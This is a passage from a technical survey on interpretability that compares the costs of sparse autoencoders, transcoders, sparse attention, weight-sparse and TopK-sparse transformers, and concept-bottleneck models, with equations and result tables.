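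The linearly predictable part of the reconstruction error shrank as the dictionary grew, which suggests that it contains features the smaller dictionaries hadn't learned. In the middle layers, the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant across dictionaries of very different sizes. New autoencoders reconstructed the unpredictable part less well than the predictable part, and the features they learned from it were harder to interpret. Searching more carefully for the best active features on each token barely reduced the unpredictable part. Predicting it from the output of autoencoders at earlier layers reduced it more.

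Curved structure in the activations might explain some of the error. Activations for a cyclic concept, such as the days of the week, can lie around a circle. A sum of a few dictionary directions always lies in a flat subspace, so it can closely match a short stretch of a curve but not its bend.

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, tested this idea on 844 public autoencoders from all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Larger dictionaries helped less at layers where the activations were more curved. Because curvature and the number of dimensions rise and fall together in real models, they also built 150 artificial datasets that varied each separately. The number of dimensions mostly determined how fast the error fell as the dictionary grew, while curvature mostly determined how much error remained at the largest size. When the data were exactly flat, the autoencoders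 reconstructed them almost perfectly.

Their results also suggest that the GPT-4 law overstates how much a larger dictionary would help at other layers. Gao and colleagues fitted the law at a layer five-sixths of the way through the network. In both Gemma models, a larger dictionary helped unusually well at about that depth and much less in the middle layers.

It's still unclear whether curvature sets a floor on the error. Only six of the Gemma layers had autoencoders in enough sizes to estimate one, and the larger autoencoders weren't all trained comparably. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that fitting a curved surface more closely may just take more and more directions, in which case the error would keep falling as directions are added.

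Even when the error falls, the dictionary may not represent more concepts. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) analyzes a theoretical model in which some features are curved surfaces. In this model, an autoencoder can lower its error by covering a frequently occurring surface with smaller and smaller pieces, and may do so instead of learning rarer features.

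Removing the dominant direction before training doesn't solve the problem either. It reduced the error in the other directions by less than 5% in every model Delisle and Tan tested except Qwen-2.5-7B.

### Training the dictionary on the model's predictions

An ordinary autoencoder spends its features on whatever makes the activations vary most, even if later layers ignore it. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained autoencoders on the model's predictions instead. They spliced in the reconstruction during training, ran the rest of the model, and minimized

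$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = \text{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where $y$ and $\hat{y}$ are the predictions of the original and spliced models, $z$ holds the feature activations, and $\phi$ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. The language model's own weights stayed frozen.

In GPT-2 small, this more than halved the increase in loss from splicing in the reconstructions, for the same number of active features. Training the standard autoencoders on twice as much data, or giving them larger dictionaries, didn't noticeably reduce the difference. The table compares three autoencoders at layer 6 that increase the loss by similar amounts.

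| Trained to match | Active features per token | Features in use | Splice cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The prediction | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The prediction and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Splicing in the autoencoder trained only on predictions left the activations in later layers much further from the original ones than splicing in a standard autoencoder did, so the model may have been reaching the same prediction by a different computation. The autoencoder's features also varied between training runs with different random starts. Braun and colleagues then added a penalty for changing the activations in later layers. This brought them almost as close to the original as a standard autoencoder did, and kept most of the gain in sparsity.

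Training took 2 to 3.5 times as long, because every step required running the language model and passing gradients back through it. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found that most of this work was unnecessary. Karvonen trained autoencoders on reconstruction as usual and switched to a mixed objective for only the last 25 million of 500 million tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\text{KL}\Big), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\text{KL}}$$

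Recalculating $\alpha$ for each batch gives the reconstruction and KL divergence terms equal weight. The reconstruction term matters because training on KL divergence alone gave nearly the same predictions but much worse reconstructions.

The short fine-tune cut the extra loss from splicing in the reconstructions by 20–50%. In Gemma-2-2B, it matched or beat full end-to-end training with 40, 80 or 160 active features, in about half the time. With 20 active features, it did worse than end-to-end training and was still improving when it ended.

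Karvonen didn't test the fine-tune on Pythia-6.9B, but that model can illustrate the effect of a similar reduction. Splicing adds 0.238 nats to its loss, leaving the equivalent of about 20% of its pretraining compute. If the fine-tune worked as well on this model, the added loss would fall to between 0.12 and 0.19 nats. By the same comparison with Pythia-1.4B, the equivalent compute would rise to between 26% and 43%.

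Lower loss didn't reliably make the features more useful. Karvonen tested the fine-tuned autoencoders on SAEBench, whose tasks check, for example, whether single features track known concepts and whether editing them changes one fact without disturbing others. For autoencoders trained with a sparsity penalty, fine-tuning improved results on both of these tests but made it harder to remove a misleading correlation from a classifier. The scores of TopK autoencoders changed less, and in different directions. Autoencoders trained end to end from the start did notably worse on several tasks than standard ones fine-tuned at the end, although their losses were similar.

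These tests reward features that are easy to separate and name. Karvonen suggested that end-to-end features may score badly because they are closer to what the model uses, which is more tangled. The changed activations in Braun and colleagues' experiment suggest the opposite, that the features work by making the model compute its output differently, but neither experiment settles which explanation is right.

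### Adapting the model to the autoencoder

The autoencoder can also stay fixed while the model learns to work with it. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves each weight matrix $W_0$ frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W_0\,x \;\to\; W_0\,x + AB\,x$$

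If $W_0$ is 2,000 by 2,000 and the rank is 64, $A$ and $B$ have 256,000 entries in total, compared with 4 million in $W_0$. Chen and colleagues inserted a frozen autoencoder and trained only $A$ and $B$ to make the spliced model's predictions match the original's.

In Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, training adapters on 15 million tokens reduced the loss added by splicing in public autoencoders by 30–55%, to between 0.01 and 0.17 nats. The reduction was greatest for larger models and for sparser or smaller dictionaries, which had more loss to recover. The adapters were still improving when training stopped. In Gemma-2-2B, adapting the model reached the same loss as end-to-end training 3 to 20 times faster. It was also faster in Llama-3.2-1B, but end-to-end training eventually reached a lower loss.

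These reductions in loss largely overlap with those from fine-tuning the autoencoder. When Karvonen fine-tuned an autoencoder and then trained a small adapter on its output, the adapter brought little further improvement, although it had achieved about 60% of the gain when used alone. A rank-2 change to the autoencoder's own weights achieved more than half of the gain. Much of the removable loss therefore seems to come from one simple error that several methods can correct.

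In the Gemma 2 experiments, Chen and colleagues put adapters only in the layers after the autoencoder. Those layers receive only the reconstruction, so the adapters can't restore information the autoencoder dropped. They can only help the later layers make better use of what is left. At least 30–55% of the increase in loss from splicing in the reconstruction in these tests must therefore have come from later layers using the reconstruction poorly, rather than from missing information.

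Whether the result still explains the original model depends on where the adapters are. Adapters placed after the autoencoder leave its input unchanged, so every feature is active on the same text as before. Later layers may use those features differently, however, so an explanation of how a feature leads to an answer applies to the adapted model and needs checking on the original. For TopK autoencoders, Chen and colleagues could also put adapters in layers before the autoencoder, which may change the feature activations too.

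A company could avoid this problem by deploying the adapted model with its autoencoder in place, if its users can accept the remaining loss. An auditor studying a model already in use can't do that, and would do better to fine-tune the autoencoder, which also gave a slightly lower loss in Karvonen's tests than adapting every layer of the model.

Adaptation helps most when researchers insert autoencoders at several layers at once. Chen and colleagues inserted public autoencoders with 50 active features each into Llama-3.1-8B. With three autoencoders, adaptation lowered the loss from 3.55 to 2.45 nats, below the loss with a single autoencoder and no adaptation. With seven, it lowered the loss from 7.83 to 2.78 nats. Adaptation therefore repaired most of the damage from combining these autoencoders. But the seven covered fewer than a quarter of the model's 32 layers, and adaptation required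 changing the model.

### Keeping the strongest neurons

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Stepan Shabalin and Mateusz Piotrowski studied how much of a model's behavior survives when they switch off an MLP's weak neurons instead of replacing its neurons with transcoder features.

The Gemma, Qwen and Llama models they studied have gated MLPs, in which two weight matrices read the input and a third writes the output:

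$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x, \qquad \text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\,a$$

Here $\sigma$ is a smooth nonlinear function and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each entry of $a$ is a neuron. For each token, Shabalin and Piotrowski kept the $k$ neurons with the largest absolute activations, with $k$ between 32 and 128, and set the rest to zero. They counted a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate features because different inputs produce them.

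Without further changes this works badly. In Gemma 3 4B, the error was larger than the error from always predicting the average output. They then trained a linear map on the output of the pruned layer:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{recon}}\,W_{\text{down}}\,\text{TopK}(a) + b$$

The two matrices can be multiplied in advance, so each neuron still writes in one fixed direction and the substitute stays as sparse as before. The training objective combined reconstruction error with the KL divergence from the original model's predictions.

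With this map alone, the KL divergence fell below that of transcoders across the models Shabalin and Piotrowski tested, but the pruned neurons left a much higher fraction of the variance unexplained. Adding a dense path from the layer's input to its output reduced the reconstruction error but not the KL divergence. They concluded that some of what transcoders reconstruct has no effect on the model's behavior.

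The comparison isn't quite even, because the linear map was trained partly on the model's predictions, whereas transcoders usually learn only to copy the MLP's output. Bushnaq and colleagues found that transcoders also degrade the model much less when trained on its final predictions, so a transcoder given the same extra training might close some or all of the gap. The results are also in KL divergence rather than cross-entropy, so they can't be converted to pretraining compute.

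The features give a separate reason to consider neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a feature as recurring if the other transcoder had a feature whose input and output directions both matched it with a cosine similarity above 0.7, and as a neuron copy if it matched one of the MLP's neurons by the same test.

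| Features in dictionary | Recurring features | Recurring features that copy neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 78% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 9,600 | 74% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 | 67% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 48% |

Most features that recurred across both runs were copies of neurons, except in the largest dictionary, where slightly under half were. A dictionary about 30 times larger had only slightly more than twice as many recurring features. In the largest, with 1 million features, about 98% had no close match in the other run. The layer has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 counting positive and negative activations separately, which is about the number of recurring features in the largest dictionary.

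The neuron copies also account for most of the resemblance between a transcoder and the layer it replaces. A layer's Jacobian describes how its output responds to small changes in its input. The Jacobian of a public transcoder at the same layer had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's. The neuron copies alone gave the same value, while all the other features together gave about 0.05.

These results give reason to doubt that every transcoder feature is part of the original model, but they don't show that the features that differ between runs are meaningless. In TopK transcoders, many of these features stayed close to their random starting directions, which partly explains the differences. In a transcoder with a different activation function, most of the working features moved away from theirs. Shabalin and Piotrowski also left open whether features that only roughly match between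 runs describe the same thing.

Neurons are worse than transcoders at representing narrow concepts. For each of 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", the researchers picked the feature or neuron that best detected the pair. The text that activated it most strongly contained the pair 75.6% of the time for transcoder features and almost never for neurons. Strong activations of a neuron were about as easy to interpret as those of a transcoder feature, but weaker ones often had unrelated meanings. For example, when Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it used three neurons that also responded to other things, while the transcoder had features specifically for red.

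### Sparse choices with dense neurons

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, took the opposite approach and left every neuron active. They argued that transcoders lose accuracy because a sum of $K$ active features can only reach a $K$-dimensional part of the output space. Their Mixture of Decoders chooses a few linear functions for each token and applies them to the full set of neurons:

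$$\text{MxD}(x) = \sum_{n} a_n W_n^\top z = (C^\top a) \odot (D^\top z)$$

The vector $z$ holds the dense neuron activations, and $a$ is a sparse vector that selects which functions $W_n$ to use. Storing tens of thousands of full matrices would be impractical, so all the functions share one matrix, $D$, and each has its own row of $C$ to rescale the outputs. For GPT-2, this gives 21,490 functions for the same total number of parameters as a transcoder with 24,576 features.

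In four models with up to 3 billion parameters, replacing MLPs this way gave a lower cross-entropy than transcoders or skip-transcoders at every level of sparsity tested, and selecting fewer functions barely raised the loss. The reconstruction error was up to ten times smaller. The selected functions were also about as good as transcoder features at detecting known topics and steering the model's text.

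But the layer is much less sparse than a transcoder. Researchers can see which functions the model used, but each function still takes thousands of dense neurons as input, and each neuron may have several meanings. The low loss therefore doesn't show that a fully sparse description could be equally accurate.

### Making attention sparse after training

To make attention sparse as well, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, fine-tuned existing models to use far fewer connections between tokens. They added an on-off gate to each one:

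$$A_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i^\top k_j)\big), \qquad \text{output} = \Big[A \odot \text{softmax}\Big(\tfrac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\Big)\Big]V$$

Ordinary attention compares the query vector $q_i$ of token $i$ with the key vector $k_j$ of each earlier token $j$. The softmax turns the results into weights for adding up the value vectors $V$. These weights can be tiny but are never exactly zero, so attention always passes some information from each earlier token to token $i$. When a gate $A_{ij}$ is zero, attention passes no information from token $j$ to token $i$.

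Training minimizes the expected number of open gates while keeping the cross-entropy at or below a target $\tau$:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{l} \mathbb{E}\,|A_l| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{CE} \le \tau$$

Training automatically raises the weight on closing gates when the loss is below the target and lowers it when the loss is above. This lets researchers choose an acceptable loss in advance and see how much sparsity it allows. An additional term keeps the predictions close to the original model's.

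| Model | Original loss (nats) | Target loss (nats) | Connections still active |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

GPT-2 and OLMo both finished within 0.01 nats of their target losses, and OLMo largely kept its scores on standard benchmarks. In GPT-2, the average attention head used far fewer than one connection per token, so on most tokens, most heads passed on nothing.

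This increase in loss is small compared with most increases from splicing in sparse-autoencoder reconstructions. A rise of 0.04 nats in Pythia-6.9B, which is similar in size to OLMo-7B, would make it perform as if it had been trained with about 75% of its pretraining compute. The percentage for OLMo-7B could be lower because it's a stronger model.

Sparser attention also made computations easier to trace. Draye and colleagues looked for the smallest set of components that accounted for 90% of a model's preference for the right answer on simple tasks, such as repeating a sequence of letters. In the sparse models, this set had up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer connections between components.

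As with low-rank adaptation, the explanation describes a fine-tuned model. The large drop in connections suggests that fine-tuning changed at least some computations, so an auditor would need to check any circuit found this way against the original model.

Sparse attention and transcoders cover different parts of the network, so researchers can combine them. Draye and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders on their sparse models and could more easily identify which heads carried information from one feature to another. However, the losses in the table are for models with their original dense MLPs. Replacing those MLPs with transcoders would increase the loss by much more than sparse attention does.

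## Measuring the cost of training a sparse model from the start

A model trained to be sparse from the start has no original dense version to compare it with, so researchers have to train a separate dense model as a baseline. The performance gap they measure depends on how closely the two models match in data, size and training.

The published figures vary widely. Transformers with almost all of their weights set to zero need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense ones of similar ability. A small transformer that keeps only eight neurons active in each MLP layer needs eight times as many MLP neurons. The company Guide Labs, which has trained interpretable models with up to 8 billion parameters, describes its overhead as a small fixed tax. Much of the difference comes from how much of the network each method constrains.

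### Extra loss and extra compute

To measure a native tax, researchers train sparse and dense models on the same data with the same tokenizer. They can then report the extra loss at equal compute or the extra compute at equal loss:

$$\Delta L(C) = L_{\text{sparse}}(C) - L_{\text{dense}}(C), \qquad r(L) = \frac{C_{\text{sparse}}(L)}{C_{\text{dense}}(L)}$$

$L(C)$ is the lowest loss that a training method reaches with compute $C$, and $C(L)$ is the least compute it needs to reach loss $L$. The compute-equivalent fraction is $1/r$, so an $r$ of 5 means a fraction of 20%.

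A small increase in loss can take a lot of extra compute to make up. Suppose both losses fall as the same power of compute, $L \propto C^{-b}$, and the sparse model's loss is always $1 + \delta$ times the dense model's. Then the sparse model needs $r = (1 + \delta)^{1/b}$ times as much compute to reach the same loss. Adebayo measured a $b$ of about 0.06 for ordinary next-token models. At that value, making up a 1% higher loss takes 18% more compute, and making up a 5% higher loss takes 2.3 times as much compute.

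The measured cost also depends on what counts as compute. In a weight matrix with one non-zero entry in 1,000, only 0.1% of the multiplications affect the result. But a GPU running ordinary matrix code still performs the multiplications by zero, so it takes as long as it would with a full matrix. A sparse model can therefore have fewer non-zero weights than a dense one but use hundreds of times more hardware time.

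### Setting most weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models on Python code. Most of the models had eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 channels. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero, keeping the same fraction in every matrix. They applied the same rule to the biases and token embeddings.

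Training started with dense matrices. The fraction of non-zero weights then fell steadily over the first half of the run, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The zeroed weights kept receiving updates, so one could become non-zero again if its update was large enough. Activations were also mildly sparse, with about one in four non-zero. A table of which token tends to follow which stayed dense, because it is easy to interpret and means the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs.

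Sparser models needed higher learning rates, so Gao and colleagues searched for the best rate in every experiment. Reusing a dense model's settings would have exaggerated how much sparsity hurts performance.

"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" measures interpretability using 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quote. For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest set of neurons and channels, called a circuit, that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average value. They measured each circuit's size by counting its connections. At equal pretraining loss, the circuits in a weight-sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense one.

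The circuit for closing strings has only nine connections, few enough to draw on a whiteboard. Two neurons in the first MLP layer detect a quotation mark and its type. An attention head in a later layer then finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. However, a later replication raised doubts about whether circuits found this way match what the full model computes.

Setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed size made the circuits smaller but raised the loss. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights reduced both circuit size and loss, because there were more possible places for those weights. The extra size takes a lot of compute on ordinary hardware, which multiplies by the added zeros.

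Training the sparse models on more tokens lowered their loss but generally made their circuits larger. A sparse model can therefore match a dense model's loss partly by becoming harder to interpret, so a fair comparison should report circuit size as well as loss.

Average loss seems a reasonable basis for this comparison, because the tokens that were hard for the sparse models were mostly hard for the dense models too. Their losses on individual tokens matched about as closely as those of two dense models trained from different random starts.

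### Where the factor of 100 to 1,000 comes from

The factor of 100 to 1,000 applies to both training and running weight-sparse models. Gao and colleagues attribute it to hardware and optimization. They don't say how much each contributes, but the technical details they give are enough to set some rough limits.

Modern chips are built for dense matrices. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on its matrix units, which process large contiguous blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on its general-purpose units, which can skip zeros. Skipping zeros could therefore save time only if fewer than about 6% of the weights were non-zero. In practice, Gao and colleagues found that it saved time only when fewer than 1% were non-zero.

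With 1 weight in 1,000 non-zero, the general-purpose units would do a thousandth of the matrix units' work at about a sixteenth of their speed, so a perfect program would run the model about 60 times faster. That would nearly eliminate a 100-fold penalty for running the model and reduce a 1,000-fold penalty to about 16-fold. In these very sparse models, multiplying by zero wastes enough work to explain the whole estimate for running them.

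Training is harder to speed up. Each weight matrix requires three large multiplications per step: one to compute the layer's output, one to pass the gradient back to earlier layers, and one to compute the gradient for the weights. The first two use the sparse weights, but the third multiplies two dense matrices. Even if the first two took no time, training would be only three times as fast.

Gao and colleagues suggest approximating which weights to keep at each step, or spreading that work over many steps. The optimizer is another obstacle, because it keeps running averages for every weight, including the zeros. When the researchers kept these averages for only the most important weights, training got noticeably worse.

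Starting from dense matrices also limits how much computation sparse training can save. If the share of non-zero weights falls steadily from 100% to almost nothing over the first half of training, it averages about 25% over the whole run. Gao and colleagues found it better to spread the decline over 80% of training for their largest and sparsest models, which raises the average to about 40%. They also reached a similar final loss when they removed most of the weights within the first few steps, so this extra computation may be avoidable.

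Gao and colleagues give no figures for the other optimization problems. Many neurons stop activating during training, and they doubt that their method searches efficiently for the best weights to keep. They see considerable room to improve both the optimization and the software that runs the models, which could take better advantage of the zeros. But any chip that handles arbitrary patterns of zeros needs extra space for wiring, so they argue that weight-sparse models can never fully match dense ones in hardware efficiency. Current chips can speed up computation on matrices with at least two zeros in every group of four, but at most by a factor of two.

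### Bridges to a dense model

Weight-sparse models are very inefficient, so Gao and colleagues also tried using one to explain an existing dense model. They trained the sparse model alongside bridges, small networks that translate between the two models' activations before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder $f_i$ that maps the dense model's activations to the sparse model's, and a decoder $g_i$ that maps in the other direction. It is effectively a sparse autoencoder whose features are the sparse model's residual-stream channels.

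If $h_i^d$ and $h_i^s$ are the dense and sparse models' activations at position $i$, one part of the training loss rewards accurate translation:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NMSE}} = \sum_i \Big[ \text{NMSE}\big(f_i(h_i^d),\, h_i^s\big) + \text{NMSE}\big(g_i(h_i^s),\, h_i^d\big) \Big]$$

NMSE is the squared error divided by a measure of the activations' size. Two more terms test mixtures of the models:

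$$\mathcal{L}_{d \to s} = \sum_i \text{KL}\Big(y^d,\; M^s_{\geq i}\big(f_i(h_i^d)\big)\Big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{s \to d} = \sum_i \text{KL}\Big(y^d,\; M^d_{\geq i}\big(g_i(h_i^s)\big)\Big)$$

Here $y^d$ is the dense model's prediction, and $M_{\geq i}$ runs the rest of a model from position $i$ onward. In the first term, the dense model processes the text up to position $i$ and the sparse model finishes. In the second, the sparse model goes first and the dense model finishes. Both combinations must match $y^d$. The sparse model also keeps its usual next-token loss.

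Gao and colleagues tested the bridges by changing one channel in a four-layer sparse model and translating the change into a four-layer dense model. In one test, the channel represented the type of quotation mark that had opened a string. The researchers gave the models a double-quoted string and changed the channel as if a single quote had opened it, which made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single quote. In another test, the channel marked lines ending in a colon. Changing it made the dense model more likely to predict a colon after `return True`, but the effect was weaker.

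These tests show that single edits carry over between the models. They don't measure how much worse the dense model would predict if it ran on translated activations throughout, so they can't replace a measurement of splice cost.

With bridges, users keep the efficient dense model, but researchers still have to train a sparse one. Gao and colleagues suggest saving compute by training the sparse model only on text related to one important behavior, such as deception or refusal. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) suggests getting around the inefficiency of sparse training by either extracting sparse circuits from dense models or finding more efficient ways to train interpretable models.

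### Progress on efficiency in 2026

Published gains since then have been modest. The replication *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* came with open code that trained models about three times faster than OpenAI's code in its author's tests. The new code also supports bridges and training on several chips at once. A threefold gain is useful but small compared with a factor of 100 to 1,000.

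Another approach is to leave part of the model dense. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes models by the researcher Drori that have a sparse core but a dense output layer. These models lose less capability than fully sparse ones.

In November 2026, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still listed both original problems. Weight-sparse training needs substantially more compute than ordinary training, and researchers have had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. That scale is far short of the goal Gao and colleagues set in 2025, a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3. They doubted that anyone would ever train a frontier model directly with their method.

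### Keeping only a few neurons active

Limiting the number of active neurons takes much less extra compute than removing weights. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained small language models whose MLP layers work like the TopK autoencoders used in the post-hoc route:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}}\,\text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}\,x)\big)$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the output is a sum of at most $K$ columns of $V_{\text{out}}$, one for each active neuron. The model computes this sum directly, whereas an autoencoder would only use such a sum to approximate an MLP's output.

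Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models, each with five layers and a residual stream of 256 dimensions, on about 4.9 billion tokens of TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. They varied the MLP width $M$, the number of neurons divided by 256, from 1 to 64. For each width they trained models with 8, 16, 32 and 64 active neurons and one with no limit. All the models shared the same data order and random seed, so they differed only in width and sparsity.

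The final loss approximately followed a simple law:

$$L(M, K) = 1.696\; M^{-0.038}\, K^{-0.015}$$

Both exponents are small, but the one for width is larger. Their ratio is $0.015/0.038 \approx 0.4$, so to offset dividing $K$ by some factor, width must be multiplied by that factor to the power 0.4. For example, going from 64 active neurons to 8 requires $8^{0.4}$, or about 2.3, times as many neurons in total.

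The main sparse model has a width of 32 and 8 active neurons, for which the law gives $1.696 \times 0.877 \times 0.969$, or 1.44 nats. Its measured loss was 1.466 nats, about the same as that of a dense model with a width of 4, which has 1,024 neurons in each MLP layer. Setting $K$ to 1,024 in the law gives 1.45 nats. The sparse model therefore needs eight times as many MLP neurons as the dense model to reach the same loss.

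The factor of eight partly reflects which widths the researchers tried. According to the law, reducing the active neurons from 1,024 to 8 requires a model about seven times as wide, which is a width of about 27. The next width they trained was 32. With the two exponents at opposite ends of their 95% confidence intervals, the law gives a factor as low as about 5 or as high as about 13.

The tax looks different when measured in weights or arithmetic:

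| Measure | Dense, width 4 | Sparse, width 32 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in each MLP layer | 1,024 | 8,192 | 8 |
| Weights in the five layers | 3.9 million | 22 million | 5.7 |
| Multiplications per token in one MLP, running the model | 0.52 million | 2.1 million | 4 |
| Multiplications per token in one MLP, training | 1.6 million | 2.1 million | 1.3 |

(These figures are calculations from the models' dimensions. The last two rows assume that the sparse model skips every multiplication involving an inactive neuron.)

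The sparse model has to calculate a score for all 8,192 neurons to find the top eight, so it can't skip the first matrix. But it needs only eight columns of the second, and during training, gradients flow only through the eight active neurons. Ordinary matrix code wouldn't skip anything, so the MLP ratio would be 8 in both of the last two rows. Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that hardware able to skip inactive neurons would remove much of the advantage of superposition. This design comes fairly close to what they had in mind, although finding the inactive neurons still takes some computation.

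The same penalty can also be stated as extra loss at equal size. If every neuron in a dense model counts as active, the law gives a loss of 1.30 nats for one of width 32. Allowing only eight active neurons therefore adds about 0.14 nats. This figure is rougher because the law's prediction for the main sparse model was off by 0.025 nats.

The law can't hold for much larger models because it has no irreducible loss and so predicts that the loss would approach zero as the width grew. Very wide and sparse models also wasted capacity. With 8 active neurons, the share of neurons that were almost never active rose from 3.5% at a width of 32 to 22.9% at a width of 64, even though the researchers regularly restarted inactive neurons during training.

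The extra neurons made the model much easier to interpret. Korznikov and colleagues picked 100 random neurons from each model and had GPT-4o-mini describe the text that activated each one most strongly. GPT-4o-mini then used only that description to predict which of 20 new examples would activate the neuron. Half of them did, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Score | 95% confidence interval |
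|---|---|---|
| Dense, width 1 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, width 4 (same loss as the sparse model) | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, width 32 (same width as the sparse model) | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse, width 32, 8 active neurons | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The sparse model scores 43% higher than the dense model with the same loss. This percentage understates the difference because guessing already scores 0.5. The sparse model scores 0.366 above chance, about three and a half times the dense model's margin. Extra width may help a little by itself, but most of the improvement came from sparsity.

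Small groups of neurons could also reproduce individual predictions. On a prompt about a hungry character, 11 neurons were enough to give the word "eat" 95% of its original probability. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the search on 15 more prompts, and for 14 of them, at most 50 neurons were enough to reach 95%. The median was 12.

These circuits leave out part of the computation because attention and the connections between neurons remained dense. The stories are also much simpler than ordinary text. A model of this size learns neurons for loud noises and the moral at the end of a story, but it has little capacity for specialized knowledge or abstract reasoning. Elhage and colleagues expected rare features to make superposition valuable, so training a model to be sparse could reduce performance more on text that contains more of them.

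### Experts that save compute

Sparsity can also reduce the compute needed to train a model. Mixture-of-experts models can have many more weights than ordinary models because they use only some of them on each token. By one estimate, activating an eighth of the weights reduces the compute needed to reach a given loss about threefold, and activating a thirtieth reduces it about sixfold.

These savings don't carry over directly to interpretable models. Korznikov and colleagues note that the active neurons in mixture-of-experts models are still polysemantic. But such models routinely have MLPs 8 to 64 times wider without a matching increase in compute, which they take as a sign that wide, sparse MLPs could be computationally practical. However, a mixture-of-experts model selects among a few large blocks, whereas the Sparse Transformer must score every neuron. Selecting blocks first would reduce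 computation but limit which neurons could be active together, which might raise the loss.

Gao and colleagues suggest combining expert blocks with sparse weights. This could improve efficiency, and using only some of the weights on each token might also make them easier to interpret.

### A concept module after a dense backbone

Guide Labs trains models whose last internal state must be expressed in terms of concepts. In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) placed a concept module between an ordinary transformer and the output layer that predicts tokens. They wrote that with this design, interpretability behaves like a "fixed tax".

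The module uses a library of more than 33,000 concepts that people can understand, such as "legal" or "politeness". Before training, a separate system labels each chunk of text with the concepts it contains, but not with where they appear. The model estimates a probability $p_t$ for each concept at every token $t$ and combines them into a probability for the whole chunk:

$$P_{\text{chunk}} = 1 - \prod_{t} (1 - p_t)$$

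For example, if a concept has a probability of 0.1 at each of ten tokens, its probability for the chunk is 0.65. Training compares this number with the label. The module also learns a larger set of unlabeled concepts to cover what the library leaves out. A further penalty discourages the two sets from encoding the same information.

In the version described in 2025, only the concepts reached the output layer. The 2026 technical report by Adebayo and the Guide Labs team adds a third part:

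$$\bar{h} = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}$$

Here $h$ is the transformer's final hidden state, $\hat{k}$ is the part made of labeled concepts, $\hat{u}$ is the part made of unlabeled ones, and $\varepsilon$ is an uninterpreted residual. The output layer is linear, so each part contributes separately to every token's score.

The three parts add up to $h$ exactly, so the trained model's output layer receives everything the dense transformer computed, just as adding the reconstruction error back after a splice restores the original activation. This makes a low tax less surprising. Guide Labs tried models without the residual, but those models lost enough capability that the team kept it. In the largest model, the concepts account for about 88% of the contributions to a token's score by absolute size, and the residual accounts for the rest. The 88%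 includes unlabeled concepts, which may remain unexplained.

The transformer before the module is also dense. The module can show that a prediction depended on a legal concept, but not how the attention heads and neurons computed that the concept applied. A weight-sparse model would expose at least some of those steps.

### Evidence for a fixed tax

The module's share of the model shrinks as the model grows. Adebayo gives the training arithmetic per token as

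$$6P + 12LdN + 6(2dn) + 6(2dR + Rm)$$

The first two terms cover a transformer with $P$ weights, $L$ layers and a hidden state of $d$ dimensions, processing passages of $N$ tokens. The other terms cover $n$ labeled and $m$ unlabeled concepts, with the unlabeled ones compressed to rank $R$. For a fixed library, the module grows in proportion to $d$, while the transformer grows roughly as $d^2L$. The module's share of the parameters therefore falls from about 89% when the transformer has 10 million parameters to about 4% when it has 8 billion.

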